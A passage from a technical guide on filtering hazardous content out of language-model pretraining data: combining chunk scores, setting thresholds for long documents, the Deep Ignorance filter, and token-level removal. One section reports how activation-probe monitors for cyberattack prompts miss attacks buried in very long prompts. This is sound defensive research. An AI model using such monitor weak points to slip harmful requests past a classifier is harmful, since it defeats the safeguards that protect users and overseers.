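Weighting the mean by chunk length changes little here, since only the last chunk of the tile paper is shorter than the others. It matters more for short documents. Suppose a web page has one full chunk that scores 0.02 and a 20-token leftover that scores 0.90. The plain mean is 0.46 and the weighted mean is 0.05. The weighting stops a short fragment from dominating the result, but it doesn't help with dilution. The same is true of a score based on the density of dangerous names in a document, which Chen and colleagues tried at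 Anthropic.

Averaging the top k scores assumes that a hazardous document has at least k high-scoring chunks. *Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024) describes search systems that use the three best sentences. The tile paper has only one high-scoring chunk, so its top-3 mean includes two roof chunks and is 0.31.

Overlapping chunks change this result. A stride of 113 tokens guarantees that some chunk contains the whole recipe, and four or five chunks then contain at least half of it. If three of them score 0.90, the top-3 mean is also 0.90. A developer should therefore set k no higher than the number of chunks that would contain most of one passage.

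A filter can allow for classifier errors by requiring a minimum number of flagged chunks. *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data* (2021) describes this kind of threshold on positive items as a natural response to noisy labels. A filter that requires two flagged chunks would keep the tile paper if the chunks did not overlap, but would probably drop it with the overlap just described. If an awkward cut made a harmless chunk score high, that chunk might be the only one flagged, and the filter would keep the document. Requiring a minimum share of flagged chunks brings dilution back, because one chunk in 59 is only 1.7%.

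#### Why noisy-OR flags harmless papers

Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that the chunk is hazardous, assumes the chunks are independent, and calculates the probability that at least one is hazardous. For the harmless paper, the probability that all 59 chunks are safe would be 0.98^59, or 30%, so noisy-OR would give the paper a 70% chance of containing a hazard.

The result gets worse as documents get longer. A harmless document of 172 chunks, or about 88,000 tokens, scores 0.97, the same as the tile paper. A fixed threshold would either drop both or keep both.

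Part of the problem is that a classifier's scores are rarely true probabilities. Hazardous documents are so rare that a typical chunk about roofs has far less than a 2% chance of being hazardous. If a score of 0.02 were converted to a more realistic probability of 2 in 100,000, noisy-OR would give the harmless paper about 0.1% and the tile paper about 90%. But checking such a conversion would take hundreds of thousands of labelled chunks.

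The chunks are also not independent. If the classifier gives every chunk 0.02 because the paper mentions clay and kilns throughout, noisy-OR counts the same weak evidence 59 times.

#### Between the mean and the maximum

Softmax-weighted rules take an average in which higher-scoring chunks have more weight. Each chunk's weight is its score in the linear version and exp(pᵢ) in the exponential version. Because exp(pᵢ) grows slowly for scores between 0 and 1, the recipe chunk has only 2.4 times the weight of each of the 58 roof chunks, and the weighted average is 0.055. Multiplying the scores by 10 before computing the weights raises it to 0.89.

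*Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) gives another adjustable rule, called log-sum-exp:

(1 / r) × log(Σexp(r × pᵢ) / n)

A small r gives a result close to the mean, and a large r gives one close to the maximum. The tile paper scores 0.04 with r = 1, 0.49 with r = 10 and 0.86 with r = 100. These rules let a developer choose how much one high score counts, but making that choice requires realistic test documents.

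### When the hazard is spread thinly

The any-chunk rule works well on the tile paper because the recipe is all in one place. Suppose instead a retired potter's memoir, also 59 chunks long, reveals the recipe only in pieces, with a hint about the frit in one chapter and a remark about the kiln in another. Twenty chunks score 0.30 and the other 39 score 0.02.

| Rule | Memoir | Tile paper | Harmless paper |
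|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Chunks above 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 6.78 | 2.06 | 1.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the any-chunk rule keeps the memoir. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would drop it, but would also drop every other document with even one chunk above 0.25. Summing the chunk scores works better because weak evidence adds up across chunks. A threshold of 2 on the sum drops the memoir and the tile paper and keeps the harmless paper.

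But the sum also grows with length. A harmless paper twice as long would total 2.36 and exceed the threshold. One fix is to subtract the typical score of a harmless chunk, here 0.02, from each chunk's score before adding. The memoir then scores 5.6, the tile paper 0.88 and a harmless paper of any length about zero. The pottery guide, which scores 0.05 throughout, gets 1.77 if it has 59 chunks and 3.54 if it has 118. This rule is therefore most likely to wrongly drop long, harmless works on subjects close to the hazard.

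Noisy-OR gives the memoir a score above 0.999, but this is little help because it also gives a harmless paper 0.70. A second model that reads the twenty suspicious chunks together may do better than any of these formulas, because it can detect whether the hints together form a recipe.

### Learning from labels on groups

*Multiple-instance learning* is machine learning from training data that has labels only for groups of items. Researchers call each group a *bag* and each item an *instance*. If an expert marks the tile paper as hazardous without saying where the recipe is, the paper is a labelled bag of 59 unlabelled chunks.

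An early application was predicting whether a molecule would work as a drug. A molecule can take many shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write this as:

Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if instance i is positive and 0 otherwise, and Y is the bag's label. If a developer defines a hazardous document this way, the any-chunk rule would always be correct with perfect chunk labels. The other rules are useful because real scores contain errors, or because the developer is concerned with a different kind of hazard.

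*Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) shows that a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in each negative bag misclassifies every one of those bags, even though it labels 99% of their instances correctly. Errors in positive bags matter less, because a filter that misses one hazardous chunk still drops the document if it finds another. Recall should therefore be higher for documents that repeat their hazardous content.

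Carbonneau and colleagues contrast this standard assumption with *collective* assumptions, under which several instances together determine the label. A photograph of a beach has to contain both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert. Identifying a traffic jam requires finding many cars.

*Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) defines two versions that match these examples. Under a threshold-based assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least a given number of instances of a certain kind. Counting flagged chunks follows the same idea, and it suits the memoir. Under a presence-based assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least one instance of each kind on a list.

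The presence-based version suits a recipe whose steps are far apart, for example with the proportions, the grinding instructions and the firing temperature in three different chunks. A developer could train a separate classifier for each part, take each classifier's highest score in the document, and use the lowest of the three as the document's score. If the highest scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the document scores 0.7 and the filter drops it. A pottery guide with firing temperatures but no proportions would score close to zero. However, the developer has to know in advance which parts matter, and a large encyclopaedia of ceramics might score high because it mentions all of them in unrelated entries.

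#### How the rule affects training

The aggregation rule also matters during training if only whole documents have labels. Training then compares each document's combined score with its label and adjusts the chunk scores to reduce the error, and the rule determines which scores change.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) works out these changes for five rules. With the maximum, training adjusts only the highest-scoring instance. With the mean, it adjusts all instances equally, so the label on the tile paper would push up the scores of all 58 roof chunks. With linear softmax, it pushes up the scores of instances above half of the combined score and pushes down the rest. Half of the tile paper's combined score is 0.20, so training would raise the recipe chunk's score and lower the others.

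They then tested the rules on ten-second sound recordings. The training labels listed the sounds in each recording but not when they occurred. The task was to find which one-second segments contained each sound. The maximum found 28% of these segments with 1,253 false positives, the mean found 48% with 3,758, and linear softmax found 42% with 2,187.

The rules differed much less for labelling whole recordings. When the team trained on a larger set of two million recordings, all five had an average precision between 0.351 and 0.362. But a sound can fill much of a ten-second clip, so the mean probably did better here than it would on a recipe that fills 1.3% of a paper.

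The comparison also included *attention pooling*, a weighted average in which the model learns the weights. When a recording lacks a given sound, training can lower the combined score by putting the weight on low-scoring moments, even though other moments still score high. A hazard filter with learned weights could have the same problem, so a developer should check the individual chunk scores as well as the document's score.

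### Experiments on long documents

Most comparisons of aggregation rules come from tasks other than hazard filtering. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath tested one on hospital notes. In *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019), a classifier predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Many patients had more notes than the model could read at once, so the team cut the notes into n pieces and combined the scores with this formula:

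(highest score + mean score × n / c) / (1 + n / c)

The constant c controls how quickly weight shifts to the mean as the number of pieces grows. The formula did 3% to 8% better than the mean alone, but that doesn't show whether it would also beat the maximum.

The formula includes the mean because one chunk may score 0.8 by mistake while all the others score close to zero. The tile paper has almost the same pattern of scores, but its high score is correct. A rule that uses only the 59 scores cannot tell these cases apart.

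With c = 10, the formula gives the tile paper a score of 0.16. If the recipe were in a document of three chunks, with the other two scoring 0.02, the score would be 0.76. The formula therefore reduces false positives on long documents, but makes the filter more likely to miss a short hazardous passage in them.

Some of the mistaken high scores may come from inherited labels, which *Noise Pollution in Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2020) identifies as a weakness of this method. The maximum would probably be more reliable with a classifier trained on correctly labelled chunks.

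Li and colleagues compared methods for document search. They cut documents into passages of 225 tokens, starting a new one every 200 tokens. Some methods combined only the passage scores, for example by taking the highest. Others combined representations, which are lists of numbers that contain more information about each passage than its score does.

Combining representations did significantly better than the best-passage rule on news articles and US government web pages, where people searched for broad subjects and the relevant material could be anywhere in a document. Simpler rules sometimes did better on collections where a single passage often answered the question.

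One of those collections consisted of genomics papers, which were the longest documents in the study at an average of 6,500 tokens. This suggests that the best rule depends more on whether the relevant text is concentrated or spread out than on document length. Another was the web collection from the TREC search competition, whose passage-based labels favour the best-passage rule.

No rule for combining chunk scores can make up for a poor classifier. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* describes a test on web pages that used BERT without first giving it extra training on another search dataset. For short queries, no way of combining its passage scores beat an older ranking method.

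Image experiments also show that the better way to combine scores depends on the data. Ilse and colleagues made bags of handwritten digits and labelled a bag positive if it contained at least one 9, which resembles looking for one recipe among many harmless chunks. The mean did significantly worse than the maximum. On 100 images of colon tissue, averaging the scores of small patches was also worse than taking the highest, with 0.866 against 0.914 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 58 breast tissue images the mean did better, with 0.719 against 0.612, but that result may not be reliable with so few images.

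### Pooling on very long prompts

The most direct evidence on dilution comes from a system that checks users' prompts to a chatbot. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests for help with cyberattacks using *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A probe scores each token, and a pooling rule combines these scores into one score for the prompt.

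The team trained most of the probes and chose their thresholds using only short prompts. It then tested them on harmful requests placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last part of a large amount of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the table, *MultiMax* is a rule that takes the highest token score from each of several learned ways of scoring, called *heads*, and adds up those scores.

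| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (softmax weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest rolling average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax on a probe trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
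| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The mean missed nearly every long attack, although it missed only about one short attack in seven. Attention weights did little better, probably for the same reason as the exponential softmax rule on the tile paper, where the recipe had more weight than any other chunk but the harmless chunks had far more weight in total. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they describe it as too quick to flag long prompts.

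The MultiMax rules had the opposite problem. They missed almost no long attacks, but in a 900,000-token prompt, there are many chances for one harmless token to score high. The 20-head version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts but only about 1% of ordinary short ones.

The highest rolling average avoided both problems. This rule takes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. A single stray token affects the average less, and text outside the window doesn't affect it directly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a simpler version for probes that uses unweighted averages. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold.

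Both problems should be milder for a hazard filter. The tile paper has 59 chunk scores to combine, while a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of token scores, so the filter has less harmless text to dilute a high score and fewer chances of a false one. The prompts were also requests for cyberattacks, not scientific papers. Still, a filter could copy the rolling average by averaging the scores of neighbouring chunks and taking the highest average. This makes sense only if the chunks overlap enough for one passage to raise the scores of several neighbours. Without overlap, averaging the recipe chunk's score with that of the chunk before it would cut the tile paper's score from 0.90 to 0.46.

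### Learned rules and second looks

A developer can train a small model to combine the chunks instead of choosing a formula. If the model takes only the scores as input, it can't distinguish a recipe from a mistaken high score any better than a formula can. A model that takes representations of the chunks as input might detect that one chunk contains proportions and another contains a firing temperature. It would add little computation because most of the computation goes into scoring the chunks, as Li and colleagues note for document search.

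A learned rule needs many labelled documents, including long ones with short hazardous passages. If nearly all the hazardous examples are papers about the hazard from start to finish, a rule close to averaging the chunk scores would do well in training but miss the tile paper.

Another option is to have a large language model review documents that the classifier flags as suspicious. For the tile paper, it could read the 44th chunk, the chunk before it (which may contain the heading), and the sentence that defines compound 4. For the memoir, it could read the twenty chunks that scored 0.30, about 10,000 tokens in all. These excerpts are shorter than the full documents, which also reduces dilution.

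The second model can only catch documents it receives, so it would miss the memoir if the classifier sent on only chunks scoring above 0.5. The first threshold therefore has to be low, which gives the second model more text to process. If the classifier sends on 1% of all chunks and the second model takes 100 times as much compute per token, the two use the same amount of compute. In the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, adding the second model would raise classification from about 0.2% to about 0.4% of training compute.

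A more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better filter. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers on artificial documents, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had the best F1 score, 0.96, and a smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. They then combined the two in a two-step filter, which was meant to make a language model trained on the filtered data do worse on questions about dangerous weapons. The model did slightly better instead, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real pretraining documents differed from the artificial ones. A developer should therefore test the second step on real documents, and record which documents it keeps after the first step flagged them, so that people can check a sample.

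### Matching the rule to the hazard

| Kind of hazard | Suitable rule | Harmless text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One short passage in a document about something else | Any-chunk rule, or the mean of the top few if chunks overlap | Any document with one wrong score, especially long ones |
| Weak hints in many chunks | Sum above the background score, or a count at a low threshold | Long works on related subjects |
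| Parts that are dangerous only together | Lowest of the highest scores for each part | Reference works that mention every part |
| Documents about a hazardous subject throughout | Mean or length-weighted mean | Documents on closely related harmless subjects |
| A mixture of these | Low first threshold, then a second look | Whatever the second model wrongly confirms |

Averaging the chunk scores loses the least text to isolated errors and does well on virology papers, but it is the wrong choice if short passages matter. Noisy-OR is hard to recommend for any of these cases unless the scores are true probabilities.

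A filter can also combine two rules, dropping a document if any chunk scores above 0.5 or if the sum above the background score is more than 2. The any-chunk rule would catch the tile paper, and the sum would catch the memoir. The filter would keep the harmless roof paper and the 59-chunk pottery guide, but it would drop a pottery guide twice as long unless a second look reversed the decision.

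## Setting the threshold when documents differ in length

A threshold that works well for web pages can wrongly drop most of the harmless books in a corpus. Under the any-chunk rule, one wrong score is enough to drop a document, and a long document has more chunks for the classifier to get wrong.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless chunks, and a mistake on one chunk makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. A harmless document of n chunks survives only if the classifier passes every chunk, and the chance of that is (1 − a)^n. The chance that the filter wrongly drops the document is therefore:

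1 − (1 − a)^n

A 30,000-token paper has four chunks of 8,192 tokens or 59 chunks of 512. If a, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless chunk, is 1%, the filter wrongly drops 3.9% of harmless documents with four chunks and 45% of those with 59. Longer chunks would therefore remove far fewer harmless documents, but only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often at both lengths. They also dilute a short recipe with surrounding text.

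### Holding the document rate steady

To wrongly drop the same share D of documents at every length, the filter needs a per-chunk false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − D)^(1/n), where n is the number of chunks in the document. If D is 1%, the classifier can wrongly flag 0.25% of chunks in four-chunk documents but only 0.017% in 59-chunk documents.

Doing this with the same classifier requires raising the threshold, which lowers recall. How much recall falls depends on how well the classifier separates harmless chunks from hazardous ones. For the table, we assume that harmless and hazardous scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the hazardous average 3.5 standard deviations higher.

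| Chunks in the document | Harmless documents dropped at a 1% chunk rate | Chunk rate needed to drop only 1% | Hazardous chunks caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 88% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% | 76% |
| 59 | 45% | 0.017% | 47% |
| 196 (a 100,000-token book) | 86% | 0.005% | 35% |

This classifier would catch the recipe for Tessaly blue 88% of the time on a one-chunk web page, but less than half the time in the 59-chunk tile paper. If the filter kept the 1% false positive rate per chunk for long documents, it would catch more than 88% of the hazardous ones, because it would sometimes miss the hazardous chunk but wrongly flag a harmless one. Such false positives would also make it drop 45% of harmless 59-chunk papers.

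A false-positive rate of 0.017% per chunk is also hard to measure. At that rate, the classifier wrongly flags one in about 5,900 harmless chunks, so a developer would have to score about 59,000 of them to see about ten false positives.

### When mistakes cluster in the same documents

In practice, a classifier's mistakes within a document are not independent. If it misjudges one page of a ceramics handbook, it will probably misjudge others, because the book uses similar words throughout. This makes the formula overestimate the document error rate. If the classifier got either every chunk of a document right or every chunk wrong, that rate would be 1% at any length.

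Most corpora are probably in between. Suppose one harmless document in ten is about ceramics and the classifier wrongly flags 8.2% of its chunks, compared with 0.2% in everything else, so the average is still 1%. The filter then drops 20% of 59-chunk documents, compared with 45% if the false flags were independent. A 20% rate is what we would expect for documents with about 22 independent chunks. For four-chunk documents, clustering makes almost no difference (3.6% instead of 3.9%).

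Clustering reduces the total loss by concentrating it on one subject. In this example, the filter drops 99% of the long ceramics documents and 11% of the other long documents.

Overlapping chunks are an extreme case. With 512-token chunks and a stride of 113, the tile paper has 262 chunks, and the formula gives a document rate of 93%. But neighbouring chunks share 399 of their 512 tokens and will often produce the same mistake, so the true rate should be well below 93%.

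### How O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold

O'Brien and colleagues built the most fully documented filter of this kind for *Deep Ignorance*. The filter targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover material that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. The benchmark comes with 24,453 papers that contain this proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

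To build the blocklist, the team had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then asked it whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of the occurrences, which left 6,178. But a published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and "immunodeficient mice", which many harmless biology papers mention.

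The blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in both of the team's test sets. Its precision was 58% on the first set and 44% on the second. The 58% figure is more informative, because the second set added web documents that the blocklist had already selected, so every harmless one among them counted as a false positive. A precision of 58% implies that the blocklist flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first set. Most of the harmless documents in that set were biology papers or rewritten versions of them.

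O'Brien and colleagues describe the matching rule in two ways. In most places they say a document goes to the classifier if it contains "two or more" listed terms, but in one sentence they say that documents without "more than two" need no further action. Under that second wording, a document with exactly two matches would enter the training data without being classified. The real rule is probably "two or more", which they also use in their summary for EleutherAI. Anyone who copies the filter should check the published code for the rule, and for the unreported chunk length and overlap.

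Like the any-chunk rule, a threshold set at a fixed number of matches flags more harmless documents as length increases. If harmless text contained one listed term per 10,000 tokens, scattered at random, two or more matches would appear in 0.7% of 1,220-token web pages, 80% of 30,000-token papers and nearly every book. A density score like the one Chen and colleagues tried avoids this, but a short hazardous passage in a long document can be diluted until its score falls below the threshold.

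O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 contained proxy knowledge. For the any-chunk rule, they set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data for annealing, a final stage of training on 50 billion higher-quality tokens. They did little further tuning, to avoid overfitting the filter to their tests.

The team effectively chose how much to remove, then set the threshold to remove that amount. Because a classifier's scores depend on its training, this threshold, which looks extremely low, cannot be compared with the 0.939 that Chen and colleagues used with a different classifier.

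The annealing documents average only about 560 tokens, so most fit in a single chunk. The team therefore set the threshold almost entirely on documents that the classifier had one chance to misjudge. The blocklist sent 9.36% of the annealing documents to the classifier, which dropped 53% of them, rightly or wrongly. If each chunk of a four-chunk document independently had the same 53% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would drop 95% of such documents. Clustering of high-scoring chunks within documents would lower that figure, but the same threshold would still drop a much larger share of long papers than of short documents.

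Short documents can also be false positives at such a low threshold. In a random sample of removed documents, O'Brien and colleagues found short texts including a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They concluded that their filters probably have high false positive rates.

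### How much each filter removed

EleutherAI's web page for its unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists test scores for models trained with each version of the filter. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. In the table, "general" is the average score on four tests of ordinary knowledge and language skills. The classifier always ran after the blocklist.

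| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Documents removed (pretraining, annealing) | WMDP-Bio, robust questions | WMDP-Bio, no choices shown | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 0.94%, 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Classifier at 0.0105 | Between 0.94% and 8.42%, 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
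| Blocklist alone | Classifier at 0.0105 | 8.42%, 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 8.42%, 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP-Bio columns. One column uses only the robust questions because the full benchmark is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. When they gave three language models the answer choices without the questions, all three still answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Removing those left 868 robust questions. For the other column, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the choices, and they left out the 197 questions that make no sense in that form.

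A developer who judged a threshold by the full benchmark would overestimate how much knowledge remained after filtering. On that benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model filtered by the blocklist alone scored 39.9%. On the robust questions, the blocklist-filtered model scored about 35%. Part of its score on the full benchmark came from skill at spotting likely answers, which no threshold would remove.

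Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the usual midpoint, cut the share of annealing documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%, but it left the model with more hazardous knowledge. When the model could not see the answer choices, filtering at 0.0105 removed 93% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and filtering at 0.5 removed 61%.

The robust scores of the three strictest filters are too close to rank them. The differences are smaller than the variation expected from chance alone, which is about 1.6 percentage points with 868 questions. The higher general averages of some filtered models should also be read with caution. In the model whose data was filtered with the blocklist in pretraining and the classifier in annealing, almost all of the gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing biology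 should improve that.

O'Brien and colleagues concluded from these results that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, since the blocklist removed a large share of the data and most benchmark scores hardly changed. That is fair for the skills they tested, but none of the four general tests uses long documents, so a model that had lost many of its books and review articles might score the same. The published shares count documents, so if long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, the blocklist removed more than 8.42% of the text.

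The pretraining data for the two main filtered models was filtered with the blocklist alone, so the classifier's threshold affected only the last 50 billion of their 550 billion training tokens. For the other 500 billion, the threshold was the number of blocklist matches.

Chen and colleagues instead chose their threshold by comparing how filters at a range of thresholds affected models' dangerous and harmless knowledge. At 0.939, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, and no harmless skill dropped significantly. When the filter was too aggressive, knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. This method provides better evidence than a removal target, but it requires training models and still gives a single threshold for documents of every length.

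### One threshold, several thresholds or a budget

This example uses the same corpus of 990 web pages with 600 tokens each and 10 books with 62,600 each. With 512-token chunks, a page has two chunks and a book has 123. The example assumes the bell-curve classifier from the first table, independent mistakes and a corpus that is almost entirely harmless.

| Rule | Pages wrongly dropped | Books wrongly dropped | Text lost | Hazardous chunks caught |
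|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 1% of chunks flagged | 2% | 71% | 37% | 88% |
| A threshold per length group, 1% of each group dropped | 1% | 1% | 1% | 82% in pages, 39% in books |
| Budget of 1% of documents | 0.7% | 34% | 18% | 78% |
| Budget of 1% of tokens | 0.03% | 1.9% | 1% | 46% |

The single threshold catches the most hazardous chunks and removes only 2.7% of documents, but those documents hold 37% of the text. A developer who reports only the share of documents removed would not notice how much text was lost. If the classifier's mistakes were clustered within documents, the loss would be smaller, but the bias against long documents would remain.

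This rule works worst for books, theses, handbooks and long transcripts. Review articles are also at risk because they are longer than most papers, and a review on a subject near the hazard may discuss every neighbouring topic that the classifier tends to misclassify.

Capping the number of documents removed doesn't fix this. The filter ranks documents by their highest chunk score and removes the top 1%, which is equivalent to applying one threshold to every document, chosen after scoring. The books still have the highest scores by chance, so a third of them are removed. Capping the number of tokens removed protects the books, but it raises the threshold so far that the filter misses more than half of the hazardous chunks, on short pages as well as in books.

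Another weakness of budgets is that they don't depend on how much hazardous text a collection contains. If a developer applies a 5% budget to each source separately, the filter removes 5% of a recipe site that contains nothing dangerous and only 5% of a virology archive that may be 20% hazardous. Applying one budget to the whole corpus avoids this, but the threshold then changes whenever the developer adds or removes a source. The 0.0105 threshold, for example, depended on a mixture in which academic papers and abstracts supplied 23% of the tokens.

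Setting a separate threshold for each length group keeps harmless books from being removed more often than other harmless documents, but it makes the filter more likely to miss hazardous content in books. A dangerous recipe teaches a model as much in a book as on a web page, yet the book needs a higher score to be removed. The only argument for the higher threshold is that removing a book discards more good text.

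The grouping also depends on how the corpus stores its records. If a website publishes a book as one file, the book's chunks face the highest threshold. If another site publishes the same book as separate chapters, each chapter falls in a shorter group with a lower threshold, and the filter is more likely to catch a hazardous recipe in it. A developer could reduce this problem by grouping documents by the length of the original work when that length is available.

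None of the three approaches is right for every corpus. A single threshold is simple and loses little text when a small research model is trained mostly on short web pages, but it could lose a large part of a corpus with many books and PDFs.

### Finding a threshold for each length group

A developer can set thresholds by length without using the formula or assuming that mistakes are independent:

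1. Collect ordinary documents from the corpus and group them by number of chunks, for example 1, 2 to 4, 5 to 16, 17 to 64 and more than 64.
2. Score every chunk and record each document's highest score.
3. Have an expert read the highest-scoring documents in each group and set aside any that are truly hazardous.
4. Set the group's threshold at the score that only 1% of the remaining documents exceed, or whatever share the developer can afford to lose.

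Because this counts whole documents, it accounts for clustering automatically. The expert has to read only the high-scoring documents, since low-scoring ones barely affect the threshold. With 1,000 documents in a group, about ten will be above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. Groups of very long documents will need more documents, and some corpora may not contain enough.

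The developer should then insert harmless stand-in passages into documents from each length group and measure how many the filter catches. If recall in the longest group is close to the 35% in the first table, the threshold keeps books in the training data but misses too much hazardous content in them.

One solution is to set a single low threshold and have a larger model check the chunks it flags. The number of chunks to check depends on the total amount of text, not on how it is divided into documents. If 1% of harmless chunks are flagged, the larger model reads about 1% of the harmless text.

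Suppose the larger classifier clears 98% of the harmless chunks it receives and confirms 90% of the hazardous ones. The false-positive rate per chunk falls from 1% to 0.02%, so the filter wrongly drops about 1.2% of harmless 59-chunk documents. It still catches 79% of hazardous chunks, compared with 47% for a length-specific threshold that drops a similar share of harmless documents. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both may misclassify the same page about glazes. A developer should therefore measure both rates on real long documents.

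## Choosing what to remove: the document, the chunk or the tokens

After the filter flags the tile paper, the developer must decide how much of it to remove from training. The developer can drop the whole paper, cut the flagged chunk, replace the flagged tokens with a placeholder, or use *loss masking*, which leaves the text in the training data but does not train the model to predict the flagged tokens.

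The table assumes that the classifier flags the chunk holding most of the recipe or, in the last two rows, every token of the recipe and nothing else.

| What the filter removes | What the model still reads | Harmless text lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | Nothing | 29,600 tokens |
| One 8,192-token chunk | The paper without about a quarter of its text | 7,792 tokens |
| One 512-token chunk | The rest of the paper and the first 17 tokens of the recipe | 129 tokens |
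| Flagged tokens, replaced with a placeholder | The rest of the paper, with a 400-token gap | None |
| Flagged tokens, by loss masking | The whole paper, including the recipe | None |

### What stays in the training data

Cutting out a 512-token chunk leaves the first 17 tokens of the recipe behind, and a different chunk boundary could leave 150 tokens of instructions. Also cutting the chunks on either side removes the whole recipe but raises the loss of harmless text to 1,136 tokens. The pipeline should store the text before and after the cut as separate records, so that the model doesn't train on a sentence that jumps from sampling notes to the middle of a table.

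Loss masking leaves flagged tokens out of the *loss*, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, but the model still reads those tokens as context for later ones. Suppose an unflagged sentence after the recipe mentions that the tiles fired at 940 °C kept their colour. The model predicts "940" with the recipe in its context, so training can still teach it something about how the recipe relates to the rest of the paper.

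Rathi and Radford warn that loss masking might let a model learn something about the hidden subject in this way. They tested it against a stricter method called *removal*, which replaces each flagged token with a special placeholder and also ignores the loss on the placeholders. The model can then no longer use the recipe when predicting later sentences, but it has to make sense of text with gaps.

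Both token methods can miss part of the recipe. If the classifier flags 360 of its 400 tokens, the other 40 stay in the training data and could include the firing temperature. A filter that drops documents can remove the whole recipe even if the classifier recognises only part of it. Dropping the paper also removes the sentence in the article that defines compound 4, which a token classifier would probably not flag.

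### False positives cost less when the filter cuts chunks

Most of the harmless text that a hazard filter discards probably comes from false positives, because they far outnumber the hazardous documents it catches.

In the example corpus of 990 web pages and 10 books, dropping documents at a single threshold lost 37% of the text. Cutting only the flagged chunks at the same threshold would lose about 1% in both web pages and books, whether or not the classifier's mistakes cluster, so the developer would not need a higher threshold for books. The filter would still catch 88% of the hazardous chunks.

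Overlapping chunks cause the filter to cut more harmless text. With 512-token chunks and a stride of 113, each token falls in four or five chunks, and the filter cuts it if the classifier flags any of them. The loss could reach about 4.5%, but it would be lower where the classifier makes the same mistake on neighbouring chunks, as it often does.

Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi tested chunk removal. The evidence on granularity compares documents with tokens.

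### How Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. They counted clinical information, drugs, human physiology and virology as medical, but not public health, psychiatry, pregnancy or non-medical genetics.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials with ordinary web pages, even their largest model did poorly on medical and biological tests, so there would have been little ability for filtering to remove.

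A token filter needs examples of medical and non-medical tokens, and labelling millions of tokens by hand would take too long. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The labelling had three steps:

1. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. One model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
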